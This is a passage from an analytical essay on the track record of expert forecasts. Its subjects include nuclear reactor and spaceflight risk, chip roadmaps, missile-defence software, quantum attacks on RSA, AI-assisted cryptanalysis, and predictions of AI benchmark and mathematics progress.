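Nuclear engineers estimated risk much more carefully. The Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), published in 1975, was the first full modern probabilistic risk assessment. It estimated that a US commercial reactor had a 1 in 20,000 chance of a core melt in any year. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but could not say whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low. The group concluded that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates.

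Six months later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Chernobyl followed in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Benjamin and colleagues count three accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, or 1 in 5,000, which is four times the predicted rate. They also suggest that the early risk was up to ten times the prediction, since the first two accidents came within about 4,000 reactor-years. The tenfold estimate is probably too high, because stopping the count soon after an accident inflates the rate.

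Three accidents are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If the study's figure applied to all reactors, the expected number of accidents in 15,000 reactor-years would be 0.75, and the chance of three or more would be about 4%. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,700, which just includes the study's estimate. The estimate was probably too low, but the evidence for this is far weaker than the evidence against NASA's 1 in 100,000.

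The worldwide count isn't quite a fair test either, because the study was about American reactors and Chernobyl had a very different Soviet design. The United States has had one core melt, and its reactors had run for roughly 4,000 reactor-years by the time of Benjamin and colleagues' count. The study's rate would give an 18% chance of at least one melt in that time, so the American record alone is no reason to reject that rate. Counting melted reactors instead of accidents, though, makes the worldwide record look worse, because three cores melted at Fukushima.

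Those three meltdowns had a common cause, the tsunami, which flooded most of the emergency generators, much as in the example of the two diesels. An analyst who treated the reactors as independent would have thought a triple meltdown practically impossible.

The causes of the other two accidents are stronger evidence against the study than the number of accidents. At Three Mile Island, poor control-room instruments, which the study had left out of its calculation, helped turn a manageable fault into a core melt. At Chernobyl, operators took dangerous actions of a kind that existing risk analyses did not cover. Benjamin and colleagues class only Fukushima as a known type of risk. Counting it alone gives 1 in 15,000, close to the study's estimate. One accident is very little evidence, but it suggests that the study's estimate may have been roughly right for the dangers it included and too low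 mainly because of those it left out.

### Can the ranking be right when the total is wrong?

Defenders of probabilistic risk assessment say its main purpose is to find weak points. In a review after the Challenger accident, the National Academies explained that NASA had relied on a list of critical items, ranked by the worst possible effect of each item's failure. Any part whose failure could destroy the vehicle went into the top category, however unlikely that failure was. An assessment that also estimates likelihood can help managers decide what to fix first.

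A risk calculation can also compare two designs. If both have the same hidden dangers, the calculated totals will be too low for both but may still show which design is safer. Boyer describes NASA using the Shuttle model for such comparisons and for judging problems that arose during a flight.

Some early risk studies identified important dangers before accidents occurred. The first Shuttle study named the boosters as the greatest risk before one of them destroyed Challenger. The Reactor Safety Study drew attention to small leaks and operator errors when regulators were concentrating on the rupture of large pipes. At Three Mile Island, a minor fault led to a small leak through a stuck valve, which the operators misunderstood. The Lewis group doubted the Reactor Safety Study's total risk estimates but recommended wider use of its method to set priorities.

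However, the warning about the boosters was based on the flight record of other rockets, so it is weak evidence that adding up failures part by part works. A ranking also cannot include a danger that nobody has listed. Benjamin and colleagues' calculation implies that a detailed assessment in 1985 would have given far too little weight to both accidents that destroyed Shuttles. Managers who spent all their money on the top-ranked risks could have made real improvements without addressing the foam.

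### New rockets and the return to the Moon

Engineers can allow for dangers they have not listed by starting from the record of other new rockets. In *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, Cross and Vesely (2018) counted 15 failures in 151 first or second flights of new American launch vehicles since 1980, or about 1 in 10. They found that part-by-part assessments had predicted much lower rates, because analysts usually model a mature vehicle whose early faults engineers have already corrected.

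Many of those early faults come from processes such as manufacturing, assembly and repair rather than from the design. *Mission Success of U.S. Launch Vehicle Flights from a Propulsion Stage-based Perspective* (Go, Lawrence and colleagues, 2017) covers 795 American orbital flights between 1980 and 2015, of which 52 suffered a launch vehicle error. It attributes about half of the errors to such processes and about a third to design.

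The base rate of failure depends heavily on which flights are counted. John Honeycutt, who chaired NASA's mission management team for Artemis II, said in March 2026 that new rockets have failed on about half of their first flights, according to *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?* Cross and Vesely's failure rate is a fifth of that, partly because they included second flights and modified versions of older rockets and left out developers with fewer than five successful launches. An analyst could defend either rate for a particular new rocket, and would have to judge how new it really was.

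Benjamin and colleagues' history of three older rockets compares each one's initial risk with the risk that the known dangers alone would have implied. The initial risk was about ten times as high for the Soviet Soyuz family, which engineers developed in a great hurry, and about three times as high for the American Atlas. For Delta there was almost no gap, because its builders started from Thor, an earlier rocket that had failed in five of its first ten launches, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Cost estimates for the pioneer plants that RAND studied followed a similar pattern.

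Cross and Vesely apply the same idea to a hypothetical new rocket. They estimate a 13% chance of failure on its first flight, or about 9% if some of its engines and other parts have already flown successfully on other vehicles. After ten flights without a failure, the estimate drops to about 1.3%.

NASA's Artemis programme, which aims to return astronauts to the Moon, had flown only once before its first crewed mission, Artemis II. That flight sent an uncrewed capsule around the Moon in 2022. KION reported that Honeycutt did not give a specific risk estimate for Artemis II, although NASA had published such figures in the Shuttle era. Honeycutt said a programme that launched regularly could probably expect a failure rate of about 1 in 50 on its second or third launch, but Artemis had not flown for more than three years.

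In April 2026 the mission carried four astronauts around the Moon and back. The heat shield on the earlier uncrewed flight had unexpectedly lost pieces of charred material, but NASA (2026) reported that this mission's shield performed as expected.

For the first two Artemis Moon landings, NASA's inspector general gave risk thresholds of about 1 in 40 for losing the crew during lunar operations and 1 in 30 for the whole mission, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency's management of moon lander risk* (2026). These thresholds are limits on acceptable risk, not forecasts, and the actual risk could be higher. The plans depend on refuelling a lander in orbit on a scale that nobody has attempted. *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* reports that the inspector general also criticised NASA for not testing the landers under real mission conditions, though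 NASA had by then added a test flight in Earth orbit before the first landing.

It will be a long time before NASA can tell from flight experience whether Artemis meets these limits. Two flights without a loss are compatible with a risk of up to 78% per flight, by the calculation used for the Shuttle. NASA would need about 90 flights in a row without a loss to show with 95% confidence that the risk is no higher than 1 in 30.

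## How well did experts foresee new chips, large software systems and quantum computers?

In the collections of long-range forecasts, those about computing were the most accurate, which Albright attributed to steady trends in capability and cost. The chip industry recorded its expectations for those trends in detail, so we can check which trends its experts understood.

### The chip industry's roadmaps

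SEMATECH, a consortium of American chip makers, developed the first semiconductor roadmaps in 1987, according to the National Academies' *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004). The effort later became international, and in the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition, Executive Summary* (2001), experts from Europe, Japan, Korea, Taiwan and the United States agreed on the main trends for the next 15 years. Sixteen working groups shared the work. According to the engineer Andrew Kahng, the chip design group set the projected figures for transistor density, chip speed and power use.

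The roadmaps were partly plans. They listed what suppliers would have to achieve for chips to keep improving, including things nobody yet knew how to do.

The density forecasts held up well. An American roadmap from the early 1990s forecast that the smallest features on a chip would measure 100 nanometres in 2007, and manufacturers reached that size several years early. It also forecast memory chips of 16 gigabits by 2007. Typical chips on sale that year held 1 gigabit, but they were less than a tenth of the forecast size, so the forecast of memory per square millimetre was fairly accurate. Extrapolating a simple trend would have been as accurate for processors. Intel's first processor had 2,300 transistors in 1971. Doubling that every two years gives 38.6 billion in 2019, and the largest processors that year had between 30 and 40 billion.

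The roadmap's forecasts of clock speed were too high. Around 2000, it projected speeds above 10 gigahertz, although there was already evidence that the limit would be below 5. Between the 2001 and 2013 editions, the expected growth fell from 41% a year to 4%. Over ten years, growth of 41% a year would make clock speeds 31 times as high, while 4% would make them about one and a half times as high. The main obstacle was heat. A circuit uses more power as its clock speed rises, and for decades engineers had offset this by lowering the voltage as transistors shrank. When they could not lower it much further, faster chips became too hot, so manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip instead.

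The industry was also far too optimistic about extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints smaller patterns by using light of a much shorter wavelength. In the early 2000s, chip makers expected to start using it later that decade. Samsung and TSMC first used it in volume production in 2018 and 2019, roughly ten years late, mainly because engineers struggled to build a bright enough light source. Transistor density still rose as experts had predicted, because engineers found ways to print finer patterns with the older light, for example by exposing each layer several times.

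A roadmap may also help its own forecasts come true. If chip makers announce that they will need a certain machine in six years, suppliers have a reason to have it ready, and each firm can count on the others. Such coordination cannot explain all the progress, because transistor counts were already doubling regularly before 1987. It was also not enough to fulfill the forecasts for clock speed or extreme ultraviolet lithography. The roadmaps probably helped many firms keep pace with a trend that had other causes, but nobody knows how much slower progress would have been without them.

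Firms could also appear to be on schedule by changing what the labels on their chips meant. Frazzoli (2020), in *Semiconductor industry now "barely in the 18 nm generation" according to IEEE*, reports that chips sold as "5-nanometer" corresponded to the 18-nanometre generation under the roadmap's definition. Grading the forecasts by product names would therefore make features seem to have shrunk much faster than they did.

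### Software for a missile defence that nobody could test

In 1983 President Reagan proposed a defence that would shoot down Soviet nuclear missiles in flight. Its computers would have to tell thousands of warheads from decoys and assign weapons to them within minutes. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, which ran the programme, appointed a panel to advise it on the computing.

David Parnas, a software engineer, resigned from the panel in 1985 and submitted a set of essays explaining why. The New York Times (1985) reported that he had helped develop software for a Navy fighter-bomber and did not object to weapons development in general. In the essays, published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985), he first explains why software is hard to test. Engineers can test a bridge under a few loads and infer how it will behave under loads in between, because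 a small change in load has a small effect. But one wrong character can make a program fail completely, and a large program can be in far too many different states to test them all. In practice, programs become reliable because people use them, find errors and correct them.

A missile defence would have no such period of use. Its programmers would not know what Soviet missiles and decoys would look like, and the enemy would destroy some of the sensors and computers during the battle. No test could reproduce a full attack, and a real one would be over before anyone could correct an error. Parnas concluded that nobody would ever have good reason to trust the software, even if it worked. The physicist Herbert Lin reached a similar conclusion in *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense* (Lin, 1985).

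The rest of the panel disagreed. The Eastport Study Group's *A Report to the Director, Strategic Defense Initiative Organization* (1986) concluded that the necessary software could be built with technology achievable in the next several years, provided designers planned the defence around it from the start. The group proposed many loosely coordinated clusters of sensors and weapons, each able to fight without instructions from a central computer. Engineers could then test a few clusters and infer how hundreds would perform.

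This answers part of Parnas's argument, because smaller programs are easier to test and the loss of one cluster would not stop the others. But the inference from a few clusters to hundreds holds only if the clusters fail independently. If they all run the same program, an unexpected kind of decoy could defeat them all at once, just as a flood can stop several emergency generators.

John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, objected in *Computing for SDI* (1985) that no law of computer science prevents even the most complex programs from being verified. He was right, but verification proves only that a program meets its specification. Parnas argued that nobody knew enough about a future Soviet attack to write a correct specification.

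In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, took a position closer to Parnas's. It saw a significant probability of catastrophic software failure the first time the system was used in a real war. It did not put a number on "significant", so its judgment could not have been scored even if such a war had happened.

Nobody built the system. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and in 1993 the United States turned to smaller defences. Bowyer (2002) still presented the dispute to computing students as a case to debate. Building the system would probably not have settled the dispute. Decades without an attack would have been compatible with both views, and a nuclear war would have provided only one trial. Later missile defences are also a poor test, because they face much smaller attacks and engineers can correct the software between engagements, which is how Parnas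 said programs become reliable.

The two sides were also partly answering different questions, so their main conclusions could both be true. Eastport's was that engineers could build the software, and Parnas's was that they could not show beforehand that it would work.

### When will a quantum computer break RSA-2048?

Forecasts about quantum computers will be easier to check, since one public demonstration would be enough. RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of very large numbers, which in RSA-2048 have 2,048 binary digits. The mathematician Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a sufficiently large quantum computer could factor such numbers efficiently, but nobody has built one yet.

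Since 2019 the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research organisation, has published yearly surveys asking experts how likely someone is to build a machine that can factor a 2,048-bit number within 24 hours. The experts choose one of seven probability ranges, such as 5–30% or 30–70%, for each of five periods: 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 years. The organisers average the bottom ends of the chosen ranges to get a low estimate, and the top ends to get a high one.

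The 32 experts in the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (2024) gave an average probability of 19% to 34% for the next ten years. A year later, the 26 experts in Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* gave 28% to 49%. Part of this increase arises because the second ten-year period ends a year later. In 2024 the low estimate was 19% for ten years and 39% for fifteen, so it rose by an average of about 4 percentage points for each extra year. If the experts had not changed their minds, the low estimate in the next survey should have been about 23%. The later end date therefore accounts for a little under half of the rise from 19% to 28%.

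The security consultant Marin Ivezic (2026), in a review with the same title as the 2025 report, rightly warns that two or three experts choosing different ranges can noticeably change the averages, but so few could not produce the whole rise. Moving one of 26 experts from 5–30% to 30–70% adds 1.5 points to the high estimate, so adding 15 points would take ten such moves. A change in who answered could have had a similar effect, since the panel shrank by six.

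Between 2019 and 2024, the experts' probabilities for any given calendar year stayed roughly the same. The organisers take this as a sign that the experts saw steady progress. It shows that the expected date was not slipping back each year, but consistent forecasts can all be wrong. According to Ivezic, however, the experts gave higher probabilities for the mid-2030s in the surveys of 2019 to 2021 than in those of 2022 and 2023, a dip the organisers blame on reduced funding during the pandemic. Only the earliest five-year forecasts can be checked so far. Low probabilities were right for those, but that is little evidence of how accurate the forecasts for longer periods are, and the experts disagree most about those.

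In 2020 Sevilla and Riedel extrapolated past improvements in quantum hardware instead of asking experts. The Global Risk Institute reports that the pair's predicted dates were later than those from the first expert survey, but broadly comparable. It is too early to tell which method was better.

### How many qubits would it take?

The date when a quantum computer could factor 2048-bit RSA integers depends on how fast the machines improve and how many qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, the task requires. Estimates of the number of qubits required have fallen greatly. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours…* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) compares its estimate with earlier ones, and *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) lowers the estimate again.

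| Year of estimate | Physical qubits needed | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 6.5 billion | 410 days |
| 2012 | 1 billion | About 1 day |
| 2017 | 230 million | 3.7 days |
| 2019 (Gidney and Ekerå) | 20 million | 8 hours |
| 2025 (Gidney) | Under 1 million | Under a week |

The earlier estimates assume somewhat different hardware, but the last two use the same assumptions, including one error per thousand operations. The twentyfold fall in the number of qubits between them therefore came entirely from better methods. Some of the fall came from running fewer qubits for longer. Twenty million qubits running for eight hours amount to nearly 7 million qubit-days, about the same as a million qubits running for a week.

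Another part came from disproving a common assumption about how many qubits factoring needs. Physical qubits are so unreliable that engineers have to combine many of them into one dependable "logical" qubit. Every known method for factoring a number with n binary digits needed at least 1.5n logical qubits, and researchers widely assumed that n was the minimum, because calculations with n-digit numbers seemed to require n qubits to hold them. In 2024 Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher found a method that works in small pieces, accepts an approximate answer and needs only slightly more than 0.5n. It required about 2 trillion of the most demanding operations, compared with 3 billion in the 2019 estimate. Gidney cut the number of these operations by a factor of more than 100 and also found a more compact way to store idle qubits.

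Gidney and Ekerå had warned that their estimate was only a ballpark figure, noting for example that doubling the hardware's error rate would raise the number of qubits by more than 10%. The later improvement in methods changed the number far more. Strictly speaking, their estimate was not wrong, because it was for one particular method, and a better method can only lower the requirement. But a security officer who watched for a machine with 20 million qubits would have been waiting for one far larger than necessary.

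Extrapolating the trend would have come much closer to Gidney's result than assuming no change, though the exact answer depends on the starting point. The estimates fell by a factor of 50 between 2012 and 2019, and at that rate they would have reached about 700,000 by 2025, close to Gidney's result. Starting from an estimate of 620 million in 2010 gives about 2 million.

The survey question may also have been the wrong one to ask. A machine that takes several days to factor the number could still be used to read secret messages, but it would not count because the question allows only 24 hours. Many systems also use elliptic-curve cryptography instead of RSA, and breaking it probably takes a smaller machine. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) cites an estimate that breaking the elliptic curve that protects Bitcoin would take under half a million qubits. Shaw, in *Q-Day Accelerated Timeline Across Wider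 Attack Surface*, calls the long focus on RSA-2048 "materially misguided". The organisers kept the question unchanged so that they could compare answers from year to year, but this made it less relevant to the decision it was supposed to inform.

### Algorithms that nobody had found

The assumed minimum of n qubits was a judgment about every possible method, including those nobody had thought of. Mathematicians made a similar judgment about matrix multiplication, one of the most common operations in computing. Multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers in the obvious way takes about n³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes only about n^2.81 steps, and by 2024 others had reduced the exponent to about 2.371. It cannot be below 2, because the answer alone contains n² numbers. Many researchers expected the best possible exponent to be exactly 2.

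The exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that 9/4 is achievable, and in November it published another that no lower exponent is. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes how several human researchers re-proved the first result and OpenAI formalised the exponent in Lean, a program that checks proofs. Ignoring constant factors, multiplying matrices with 10,000 rows would take 100 million steps if the exponent were 2, and takes a billion with 9/4.

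The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues expressed "extreme confidence" that the exponent was 2. He doubted them because there was no strong argument for it. This is one person's recollection, and the colleagues left no probabilities to score, but the evidence for 2 does seem to have been weak. Researchers had kept finding faster methods and had failed to prove that any exponent above 2 was necessary. But they would also have failed if such a proof existed and was very hard to find. Aaronson wrongly expected a proof of this kind to be almost as hard as settling P versus NP, the most famous open problem in the field.

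Extrapolation would not have helped here. The best known exponent had fallen by only about 0.005 since the late 1980s, and then it fell by 0.12 within weeks. Forecasts that continued the trend would have been right for more than thirty years but would have missed the only important change.

Cryptographers routinely make this kind of judgment because they rely on nobody finding a fast way to solve certain problems. HAWK is a digital signature scheme that a team including researchers from Leiden University designed to resist quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports an attack on HAWK that its AI model Claude Mythos Preview found in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The researcher who supervised the model was not an expert in this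 branch of cryptography.

For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to break. The designers could have restored the original security by doubling the key size, but HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, and they withdrew it the next day.

Earlier work had proved that an attacker could exploit a certain kind of hidden symmetry, but left open whether HAWK had one that could be found. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), stresses that the attack combines well-known tools, and says that too few people have studied such problems for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain. Surviving two years of review is therefore reassuring only to the extent that the reviewers were likely to find a flaw if there was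 one. Late failures had happened before without AI, as when SIKE, a candidate in an earlier US competition, turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop.

AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, has had far more scrutiny since its adoption in 2001. Mythos made the best attack on a version with 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling 200 to 800 times faster, but the attack is still wholly impractical and does not threaten the full cipher. This fits the idea that more heavily scrutinized designs deserve more trust, although AES's messier structure also gives attackers less to work with.

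The AI model was at first too pessimistic about AES. Its early runs ended with messages that there was nothing easy to find in such a well-studied cipher, and it found the improved attack only after a researcher repeatedly told it to look for new ideas. Whether a better attack appears depends partly on how hard people search for one, and HAWK's reviewers could hardly have anticipated a search that cost $100,000 and took less than three days.

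## How well have experts predicted what AI systems would be able to do?

The founders of artificial intelligence expected it to advance much faster than it did. In 1957 Herbert Simon, who had helped write one of the first AI programs, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, forty years after the prediction. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work that people can do.

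Later researchers were no better at predicting when human-level AI would arrive. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed 95 such predictions, and the most common answer was 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts contradicted each other, and their answers looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had already failed. But nobody had built such a system by 2012, so Armstrong and Sotala could only identify predictions that were too early.

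More recent forecasts are easier to check because many concern benchmarks, standard sets of test problems for AI models. Most of these forecasts have been too pessimistic. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt tracked benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The actual scores were in "the far right tail" of what they had thought possible.

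### The 2022 tournament

The 2022 tournament on threats to humanity included questions about AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and disease. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants worked through four stages over several months, and the organisers rewarded them for persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy. They made their last forecasts in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 questions had known outcomes, and the institute scored the forecasts on those questions.

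The table shows the probabilities that each group gave to the AI results that actually occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
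| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and domain experts were both badly surprised, and the superforecasters were more surprised every time. On the olympiad question, superforecasters gave the actual outcome a 2.3% chance, for a Brier score of 0.95, and domain experts gave it 8.6%, for a score of 0.84. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

Superforecasters and domain experts underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median domain expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from domain experts. Domain experts expected faster progress than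 superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate for climate technology.

The two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found a gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups of participants, small enough to be due to chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the participants.

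Individual participants were still no more accurate than a forecast of "no change" or an extrapolated trend. The median of all their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the extrapolated trend. AI scores rose sharply, so the "no change" forecast must have scored well on other subjects.

The correlations between forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The organisers therefore could not use short-term accuracy, as they had hoped to, to judge whose views about human extinction to trust. With only 38 outcomes, few of them about AI, the test could easily have missed a modest relationship. Some of the remaining questions are more like the ones whose results surprised people. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm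 by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, and domain experts gave 9%. The superforecasters were further off than the domain experts on all four AI results, so their low figure deserves less trust than their record in politics would suggest.

### Forecasts for 2025

A less formal survey produced much better forecasts. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the survey, which the website AI Digest ran between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 and which 421 people answered. The research organisation Epoch AI helped to analyse the results. Most respondents came through social media and a newsletter. Nearly three-quarters reported some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so as a group they expected much faster progress than most researchers did.

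| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

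The median forecast was very close to the actual score on the AI benchmarks RE-Bench and FrontierMath. It was 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, 13 points too low on OSWorld, and 20 points too low on Cybench. Each forecast was far more accurate than assuming that scores would not change.

In December, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-bench Verified score from 55% to about 72%. This helped anyone who answered afterward, because they had to predict only the rest of the year's progress. The near-perfect RE-Bench forecast may also have been partly luck, since the final score comes from one model on five of the seven tasks, and testers had not yet tested some of the strongest competing models.

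Epoch AI looked for reasons in the few dozen written explanations. On Cybench, many respondents based their forecasts on how hard the tasks seemed rather than on the trend in scores. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test for fear of scrutiny, a mistake more about incentives than about the technology.

People who expected human-level machines before 2030 tended to forecast higher scores, but they were no more accurate than the others. As in the tournament, people's views about the distant future were a poor guide to how accurate their forecasts for the next year would be.

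### A panel that answers every month

The survey's respondents were volunteers with fairly short careers. Governments are more likely to consult the kind of people on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. It recruited 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. For most quantities, each person gives a middle estimate and a range meant to contain the true value half the time. The experts typically spent 44 minutes on each survey, compared with the five minutes investigators spent forecasting their own clinical trials.

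In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected a score of 90% or more. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the best score had reached 94% by September 2026. Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel, was more optimistic than most about 2030, forecasting 97%, but he expected only 32% by the end of 2026.

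The panel's forecast for hard programming problems became outdated even faster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected AI to score 14% on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The survey closed on 20 December 2025, and just afterwards OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

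That comparison makes progress look somewhat faster than it was, because the set contained only 15 problems. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, though not all the same one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, which raised the number solved by at least one model from three to five. But the experts were asked to forecast the score, and Todd gives the best score at the end of 2025 as 53%, so their forecast was clearly too low.

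Another question concerned the length of software tasks that AI can complete. The evaluation organisation METR measures a task by how long it takes a human expert, then estimates the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives METR's highest estimate as 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In under three weeks, the figure had risen by 1.6 of the 1.9 hours that the median expert had expected over eight months. By October, Todd thought that his forecast of about 6 hours by the end of 2026 was on track.

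These early results somewhat exaggerate the panel's pessimism, because AI can beat a forecast for 2030 at any time but cannot fall short of it until 2030. It is harder to explain the size of the misses this way, since AI passed the median forecast for 2030 on two benchmarks within about a year of the surveys, and on one of them within weeks.

The panel has not brought its long-range forecasts forward by nearly as much. In spring 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047. To meet the definition, AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Experts who were wrong about benchmark scores could still be right about this, for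 example because real jobs involve many things that benchmarks leave out.

### Famous open problems

Forecasts about research mathematics fell even further short. The longest series of forecasts comes from AI Impacts, which surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. According to its *FAQ*, the organisers ask almost identical questions each time so that they can track changes.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 2,778 researchers surveyed in October 2023 gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than respondents to the 2022 survey had predicted. They also gave at least even odds that AI would reach several smaller milestones by 2028, such as building a payment-processing website and fine-tuning a language model. Models that can reliably do three-hour software tasks can probably already build such a website.

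Todd reports that AI Impacts asked over 1,000 researchers in December 2024 when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The median answer was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute selected the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by the time of the survey.

In 2025 Murphy and colleagues' panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Problems by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem*, which opened in October 2024, the median forecast from 17 people was December 2035. Top forecasters were no better with only months to go. Alexander (2026) recalls in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters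 gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year.

In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes both results. Alpöge released his proof as 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, without an ordinary paper. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that within a day volunteers had confirmed that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis and had run the proof through several independent checkers.

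A forecaster who gave the event a 5% chance scores 0.90 on the Brier scale, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. The panel's forecast of 60% by 2040 scores 0.16, because the experts thought the event more likely than not and it happened well before the deadline. Scoring the median date of 2054 in the same way would require knowing what probability the researchers would have given to the event happening by 2026. That probability was probably small if they were typical of people who name such distant dates.

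The Metaculus question requires an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. Alpöge worked with Claude, so his proof may never count, even though Claude's contribution clearly qualifies as substantial help under the panel's wording. The crowd could also have given a later date because it expected journals to be slow, but that would not explain a gap of nine years.

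Mathematicians, who knew the problems best, were also surprised. On 6 October OpenAI announced solutions to a large number of open problems, and Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected responses over the next few days. Tim Santens wrote that one result, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, was something "I thought was complete science fiction". Roman Sauer was stunned that a technique from his papers had helped to solve two quite different problems. These reactions came after the event from people who chose to write in, so they show that some mathematicians were surprised but don't measure how surprised mathematicians were overall.

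In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, correctly predicted this kind of progress in mathematics, a forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy". Todd, who mentions both, had given it only a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. He had expected a larger gap between AI's performance on hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and its performance on problems that need a new idea. This was reasonable in 2025, when there were few examples of AI doing the second kind of work. A forecaster with this view could still predict benchmark scores correctly but miss the most important result.

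### Forecasts that were too early

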